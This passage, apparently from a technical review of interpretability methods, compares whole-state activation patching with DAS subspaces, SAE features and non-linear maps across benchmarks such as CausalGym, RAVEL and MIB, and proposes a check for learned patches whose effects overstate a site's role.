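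Patching a site alone can underestimate its role, because the model's output may depend on information from two places at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each site together with one other region of the same layer and subtracted the effect of patching that other region alone. They used whichever context gave the site the larger effect on the training pairs. DAS was still significantly higher than this stronger reference at 15,998 sites.

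At 4,300 sites, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call off-route, DAS had a significant positive effect but the whole-state patch did not, even in its best context. The median DAS effect at these sites was 4% of the total effect, but one in ten was above 43%. An off-route site might contain two signals that cancel, as Wu and colleagues suggested for the MLP in GPT-2 Small. In that case, the learned direction could isolate a real signal, but the site would still contribute almost nothing to the model's output on these prompts.

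Much of the excess came from changes in later attention patterns. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all of these patterns at their base values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while the whole-state patches lost only 10% of their summed effect. At off-route sites, DAS lost 75% of its effect.

The algebra for the output also applies to an attention score. Let a be the gradient of a head's score for the patched token. A whole-state patch changes the score by about a · Δ, which is zero if the head doesn't read the difference between the runs. Even then, patching only along a direction halfway between a and Δ can raise the score by half the product of their lengths. If the token normally gets 1% of the head's attention, raising its score by 4.6 gives it about half. This derivation covers only the first layer that reads the patched state. It predicted where DAS works through attention no better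 than simple measures such as the size of the difference between the states.

For example, in the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced only 9% of the total effect, while patching the DAS direction there produced 86%. The direction worked almost entirely one way. In one training run, patching from a negative source review made the final token attend more to "cherished" and changed the answer strongly, while patching from a positive one reduced that attention and moved the answer by only 3% of the total effect. Averaging over both kinds of pair hides this asymmetry.

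The choice of target matters even more at these sites. A squared error with the total effect as its target still gave a median excess of 9% of the total effect over all sites, close to the 11% for cross-entropy. Most sites don't carry the total effect, so a loss with that target pushes the direction too far. Bao and colleagues' loss has the same problem, because its target is the source run's final output. It produced off-route effects at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect in its best context.

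When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the whole state's effect at the same site as the target of the squared-error loss, the learned direction's effect ended up close to it. This match doesn't validate the direction, because the direction was trained to produce it. The directions they computed without training are better evidence for their account. Outside IOI, the difference of means had 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole state, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect of the whole state.

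### Re-examining the CausalGym ranking

CausalGym scores a method by how far its patches move the log odds from the base answer towards the source answer. It takes the score for the best region of the sentence at each layer, then averages these scores over layers. Across the nine published model sizes, the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times the whole-state score. DAS beat the whole state in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740 comparisons.

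Some individual scores are hard to explain as the model's own behaviour. One task asks whether a sentence should continue with "ever" or "never". Pythia-14m, the smallest model, chose correctly only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. The whole-state patch scored 0.10 on this task, but DAS scored 5.50.

The benchmark's own control, which subtracts each method's score on arbitrary labels, already reduced the advantage of DAS. In Pythia-1b, DAS scored 3.34 after this subtraction and the whole-state patch scored 4.29. But the control can't show whether the model uses a particular site. The whole-state comparison helps to test that.

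Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code mistakenly swapped the token positions of the base and source prompts. This affected the 19 of 29 tasks whose prompts can differ in length. They reran those tasks on the five smallest Pythia models with the positions corrected. The median score for the difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and the linear probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS stayed at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. The published scores therefore understate how well the simpler methods work, and the corrected scores fit the theory closely.

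The benchmark's conclusions about where information travels are better supported. In sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" allows the continuation "any". Arora and colleagues concluded from their DAS map of Pythia-1b that the information that "any" is allowed moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patches showed the same path. Their effect was strongest at "No" up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at "has" in layers 5 to 8, and at the main verb from layer 9.

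But DAS also still showed a strong effect at the first word after the information had moved elsewhere. In layers 6 to 8, the DAS effect there was 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while the whole-state effect was at most 6% of the total effect. At least 97% of the DAS effect disappeared when attention was held fixed. Someone relying only on the DAS map could conclude that the model still reads the first word in these layers.

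### A sentiment direction above 100%

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a single direction that represents whether a text is positive or negative. They trained directions on short, templated movie reviews and measured how much of the logit difference between positive and negative reviews each patch transferred. In Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction transferred 109.8%, the difference of means 73.9%, and logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, 71.1%.

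Their DAS loss was the logit difference itself, so it kept improving as the effect grew, with no target value. The evaluation patched the direction at every position of a layer, where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. The score of 109.8% therefore can't mean that the direction carries more of the model's normal sentiment signal than the whole state does.

The excess may also be noise. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on seven models, with 22 to 28 test prompts each. Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The intervals for six models included 100%, and the seventh was entirely below it. Pythia-410m scored 198.8%, but its interval ran from 91.9% to 271.0%. That interval included 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts, and they chose the interval method after seeing this model's first result. The code also trained each direction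 only at the adjective, so the loss never directly rewarded a large effect from patching every position.

The original results show a clearer problem with transfer. On the template, subspaces of one, two and three directions all scored between 109.8% and 110.4%, so the extra directions didn't help. On real one-sentence reviews, Tigges and colleagues found that the score fell with each added direction, from 47.0% to 42.8% to 35.9%.

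### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the whole-state effect at the same site.

1. Measure the whole-state effect in its best context, with a confidence interval. Choose the context on the training pairs and measure the effect on the test pairs. At a complete cut, use the total effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the interval for this ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the loss selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
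3. If the learned effect is clearly above zero but the whole-state effect isn't, don't conclude that the model uses the site. If the learned effect is also significantly larger than the whole-state effect, report the site as off-route.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with later attention patterns held at their base values. The whole check needs no gradients and takes at most five patched runs per test pair at each site, though choosing the context takes extra runs on the training pairs.

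The table shows the results of the check at two sites in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the word "cherished" in the movie review and the last word of "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". Effects are percentages of the total effect.

| Measurement | "cherished", layer 10 | "very", layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state effect in its best context | 10.2% | About 0%, at most 4.2% |
| DAS effect | 86% | 49% |
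| Ratio | 8.5 | Not meaningful |
| DAS effect with attention fixed | 9% | 43% |
| Conclusion | Excess, mostly through attention | Off-route, little through attention |

The second site shows that a learned patch can have a large off-route effect without changing attention. The model computes its answer from the last token's position, so a patch there can affect the output without an attention head moving it from another position.

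Accuracy is a poor substitute for comparing effect sizes. At the final state, cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 cases. In 317 of them, DAS and the whole-state patch both changed every test answer correctly, so both had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even though DAS had the larger effect.

### What the size of an effect can't settle

A direction can pass the check and still work through a dormant unit. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect on the output as patching the whole state, so the ratio is 1 even though the patch uses the dormant second unit. A squared-error loss that targets the whole-state effect would be as low for this direction as for the genuine one.

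The check flags the suspicious MLP direction in GPT-2 Small, which had a far larger effect than the whole MLP. But it also flags the residual direction, for which Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence. A ratio above 1 means the measured effect overstates the site's normal contribution, but the direction may still be related to the right variable. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction either, because the variable may be spread over several directions or sites.

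The reference is also incomplete. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the last token of each region, and at most two regions at a time, so they could have missed an effect that depends on earlier tokens in a region or on three regions together.

The comparison also works only if the desired answer is the source prompt's own answer. In many DAS experiments it isn't, for example when the goal is to change one variable while keeping another, and the whole-state effect is then the wrong target. In Geiger and colleagues' small network for "p and q", suppose only q is true in the base run and only p is true in the source run. Copying just the direction for p raises the output by 1.28, enough to give the correct answer, "true". Copying the whole state raises it by only 0.68, because that also makes q false.

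## Choosing a unit that fits the claim

Patching a whole state copies everything in it at once, so it can show that a site carries the information behind an answer, but not that the site represents one piece of information separately from the rest. Two benchmarks compare units on the second claim, which is harder to establish.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested units on facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes each. Suppose the claim is that part of the state at "Paris" represents the city's continent. Patching that part from "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", while the same patch into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

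The benchmark scores both requirements:

cause = share of patches that give the source's value when the prompt asks about the target attribute

isolation = share of patches that keep the base's value when the prompt asks about another attribute

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

A score near 50% is no evidence that a unit separates the attributes, because patches that don't separate them can score about the same. A patch that copied everything about Tokyo would score 100% for cause and 0% for isolation, an average of 50%. A patch that did nothing would score 0% for cause and about 95% for isolation, because the model answers about 95% of these prompts correctly, so its average would be about 48%.

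The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. The site is the residual stream at the entity's last token. "Entries" are single coordinates of that stream, which the paper calls neurons. The two-part loss also rewards patches that leave the other attributes unchanged.

| Unit | Method of choosing it | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | None | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | Sparse classifier | 39.5% | 39.1% |
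| Sparse autoencoder features | Sparse classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace | Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Entries | Learned mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Entries | Learned mask, two-part loss | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Subspace | DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace | DAS, two-part loss | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the target attribute, so it often changes other attributes too. On new cities, the subspace for "country" changed the country in 83.8% of tests but preserved the other attributes in only 30.1%. With the two-part loss, these figures were 65.6% and 82.7%. Larger subspaces generally changed the target attribute more often but preserved the others less often.

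On new verbs, even the best method, DAS with the two-part loss, averaged 8.8% for cause and 90.2% for isolation. Its overall score of 49.5% is close to that of an empty patch.

None of the five supervised methods could separate certain pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and language or its latitude and longitude. The model may not store them separately. But all five methods patch only entries or linear subspaces, and that restriction could also explain the failure.

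The best layer also depends on the claim. The subspace for "country" had a fairly high cause score from layer 8 on, but isolation rose from about 50% there to 80% at layer 16. An experimenter who chose the first layer where the patch worked would have patched a site where the attributes were still mixed.

### Sparse autoencoder features and their error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts a state h into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the state from them:

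f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂ f + b₂

h = ĥ + e

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and e is the error that remains after rebuilding. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the activations. The SAEs in RAVEL had 16,384 features for a state with 4,096 entries.

Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, which is a column of W₂. Patching one feature replaces its activation with the source run's value:

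h_patched = h_base + (fᵢ,source − fᵢ,base) wᵢ

This moves the activation along one direction, but the encoder determines how far, which can remove interference. In the earlier example of three features that share two dimensions, a subspace patch wrote −0.5 of the first feature into the base run, although neither run contained that feature. An SAE with the same directions and no bias sets that −0.5 to zero, so patching the first feature correctly changes nothing.

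The SAE's reconstruction error needs to be handled separately. Suppose the base state is (2, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (1.8, 0.6). Continuing the run from the reconstructed state removes (0.2, 0.4) even when the patch changes no features, and part of any measured effect comes from that removal. The formula above avoids this by keeping the base run's error.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the SAE's reconstruction error as a separate unit that can be part of a circuit. Arora and colleagues followed this approach when comparing SAE features with neurons. Copying all the features and the error then reproduces the source state exactly. If a circuit works only with the error included, some of the mechanism lies outside the features.

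RAVEL built the patched state from the SAE's features alone, without its reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues note that an SAE with a larger error is less faithful to the model. The other units in their comparison have no such error, so the SAE's low score may be partly due to the information it lost.

### The same units on MIB

RAVEL used a classifier to choose SAE features and principal components, but a classifier can pick features that correlate with an attribute without affecting the answer. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem in MIB's second track, which tests whether a unit carries a particular variable. They chose among entries, principal components or SAE features by training a mask on the patched output.

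In the multiple-choice task, the variables are the letter of the right answer and its position in the list. Suppose the options are labeled A to D in the base prompt and P to S in the source prompt, where the right answer is second. Patching the letter should make the model answer "Q", while patching the position should make it answer "B".

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer for each unit.

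| Unit | Answer letter | Answer position | Carried digit in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 100% | 68% | 45% | 62% |
| Entries | 100% | 73% | 58% | 80% |
| Principal components | 99% | 74% | 56% | 74% |
| SAE features | 99% | 65% | 55% | 72% |
| DAS subspace | 100% | 91% | 65% | 83% |

Patching the whole state works as well for the answer letter as patching any finer unit, because the desired answer is the source prompt's own. It does much worse for position, because the patch must keep the base prompt's letters. On the continent task, half the tests require the answer to stay the same, so a score of 62% is only modestly better than not patching at all.

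SAE features did no better than plain entries, even with a mask to choose them. MIB doesn't score the number of units in a patch, so this is consistent with the result that SAE features give much smaller circuits than entries of an MLP's output. The comparison with DAS is uneven because DAS learns its directions from the labels for the variable, while the public SAEs were trained without them. Principal components had a further disadvantage on the multiple-choice task, which has only 110 training examples.

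As with the earlier Boundless DAS search, the weak results for the carried digit don't rule out a non-linear representation.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report later entries to this track, including one from a team that added non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama, the team's best version raised the best-layer score from 83% to 89% for continent, from 64% to 79% for country and from 70% to 79% for language. Only one version had a result for the carried digit, and it scored 65%, the same as ordinary DAS. A simple tanh function did about as well as a version that also trained with an extra MLP, so most of the gain didn't require a very flexible method.

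### What to ask of a unit

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare units as causal mediators. They judge a mediator by how fine-grained it is, whether it is a bottleneck for the information, and whether it is part of the model or learned by researchers on top of it.

These criteria often conflict. A layer's output is part of the model and easy to search, but it mixes many kinds of information, and patching it often has side effects. Neurons are finer, and researchers can still test them one by one, though a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets of neurons. Directions can match a concept more closely, but researchers have to rely on an optimiser or a classifier to find them, and may have to learn them again after fine-tuning the model.

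The survey therefore suggests choosing the unit according to the goal. Layers, heads or neurons may be enough to locate a behaviour. For testing a specific hypothesis about an intermediate variable, it suggests learned subspaces. For explaining a behaviour without a hypothesis, it suggests fine units from unsupervised methods such as SAEs, though researchers must then label the features.

It also calls for more work on non-linear mediators, and gives days of the week as an example of a concept that needs more than one direction. Language models arrange the seven days in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace, so an ordinary subspace patch with two directions can capture the whole circle. A concept that looks non-linear may therefore need only a linear unit with more dimensions.

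### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates a state, swaps some coordinates and rotates it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible map φ can take the place of the rotation:

h_patched = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

They prove that a perfect map then exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

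- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The map can succeed by acting as a lookup table. Because every input has its own state, the coordinates from the base run can identify the base prompt, and those from the source run can give the variable's new value. The inverse map can then send each combination to a state that produces the required answer. In that case the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the final state into an answer.

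This proves only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using small reversible neural networks. They first tested them on the equality task from the original DAS experiments. With linear maps, they found the program's variables much less reliably in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the variables were located. That difference disappeared with non-linear maps, which worked almost perfectly in all three layers. The most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80% even in untrained networks.

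They then tried to align the name-position program for IOI with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, and a lower IIA in the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in parallel with the model's performance.

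The maps failed on test prompts with names absent from training. This suggests that they had learned something about particular names rather than a general representation of position. By contrast, the linear direction that Makelov and colleagues found for name position in GPT-2 Small worked on new names.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't entirely remove the problem. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, and suggested that these maps may also learn part of the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite this alongside other cases in which a learned patch seems to do more than the network does.

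Arad and colleagues accept the concern when discussing the non-linear entries to the shared task, and want more controls to show that those methods find variables in the model instead of learning the variables themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear representation. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and expect that researchers will have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Until there is a better rule, a non-linear map should at least fail on a random network and succeed on values that weren't used to train it.

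### Where an edit works

Someone who wants to change a model may not need to know how it represents a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layers to edit, because those with the strongest tracing effects aren't generally the best choice.

One reason may be that tracing and editing depend on different properties of a layer. Tracing tests whether restoring a state brings back the original answer. An edit has to respond to the subject and add something that later layers turn into a new answer. As a made-up example, suppose layer 15 adds 4 points to the logit for "Paris" and no other layer adds to the logit for "Paris" or "Rome". Tracing would then identify layer 15. But if layer 10 can also detect the subject, an edit there could add 6 points to the logit for "Rome", which the residual stream would carry to the output. The edit would change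 the answer to "Rome" even though layer 10 had no part in the original answer. The equivalence between subspace patches and rank-one edits shows that an edit can also work through a dormant pathway.

The choice of unit, as well as layer, may matter for control. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues found removing SAE features considerably more effective than removing neurons. Mueller and colleagues add that there was still little evidence about which units work best for particular applications. Comparing the edits themselves, including their side effects, is safer than choosing a site from a heat map.

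### Matching the unit to the claim

The table starts with claims that need only coarse units. A finer unit can support the same claim, but there are usually more ways to go wrong with it.

| Claim | Coarsest unit that can support it | Artifact to fear | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that decides the answer passes through this token at this layer | Whole residual-stream state | An unnatural mixture of base and source states | Use natural prompt pairs and patch in both directions |
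| This layer or head supplies the information | Its whole output | Effects that cancel, or backup components | Patch parts of the unit separately and related heads together |
| This head chooses where to attend because of a particular signal | Its query or key | Saturated attention, or a query that no longer matches its key | Record the scores and patch both sides together |
| These neurons produce the behaviour | A set of MLP hidden activations | A mask that overfits | Remove the set on new prompts and compare with similar random neurons |
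| This site represents one variable separately from others | Linear subspace or SAE features | Other variables in the patch, a dormant pathway, or SAE error | Test that other answers stay the same, split the direction, and compare with the whole state |
| The model follows this algorithm | One subspace for each intermediate variable | A map that learns the task itself | Try rival programs, random networks and unseen values |
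| Changing this site controls the answer | Any unit that works | Mistaking control for normal use | Test the intervention on new prompts and measure its side effects |

With carefully designed prompts, a coarse unit can be enough to support a finer claim. If the two prompts differ in only one variable, even patching the whole state can copy only that variable and whatever the model computes from it. Such prompts are harder to write for attributes that change together, such as a city's country and language.

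### Where GPT-2 Small decides name position

Asking where GPT-2 Small "decides" the position of the repeated name in the IOI task combines several of the claims in the table.

The broadest claim is that the last token carries the position after layer 8. A whole-state patch is enough to test this, without a learned direction, if the prompts differ only in the order of the first two names, because the right answer is then the same in both. Patching there reversed the model's average preference between the names.

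The next claim is that particular heads move information about the position to the last token. Testing this calls for patching whole head outputs. Patching the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads together also reversed the preference.

Testing whether these heads keep the position separate from the name requires finer units. Mueller and colleagues did this by predicting the logit difference after patches that reversed the position, the name or both. The best assignment of whole heads used 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for position and 8.10 for the name. Using DAS to find subspaces of the heads' outputs instead lowered the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. Whole heads are therefore a reasonable approximation for position, but a poorer one for the name.

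Choosing the MLP in layer 8 would be a mistake. A learned direction there can influence the answer, but it failed the splitting test, so there is little evidence that the model normally uses it.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 bring the position to the last token, where the name movers use it. It doesn't show that those heads compute the position, because they read what duplicate token and induction heads wrote at the second mention of the repeated name. To find where the model computes the position, the experimenter would have to patch those earlier heads at the second mention, using prompts that differ only in the order of the names.
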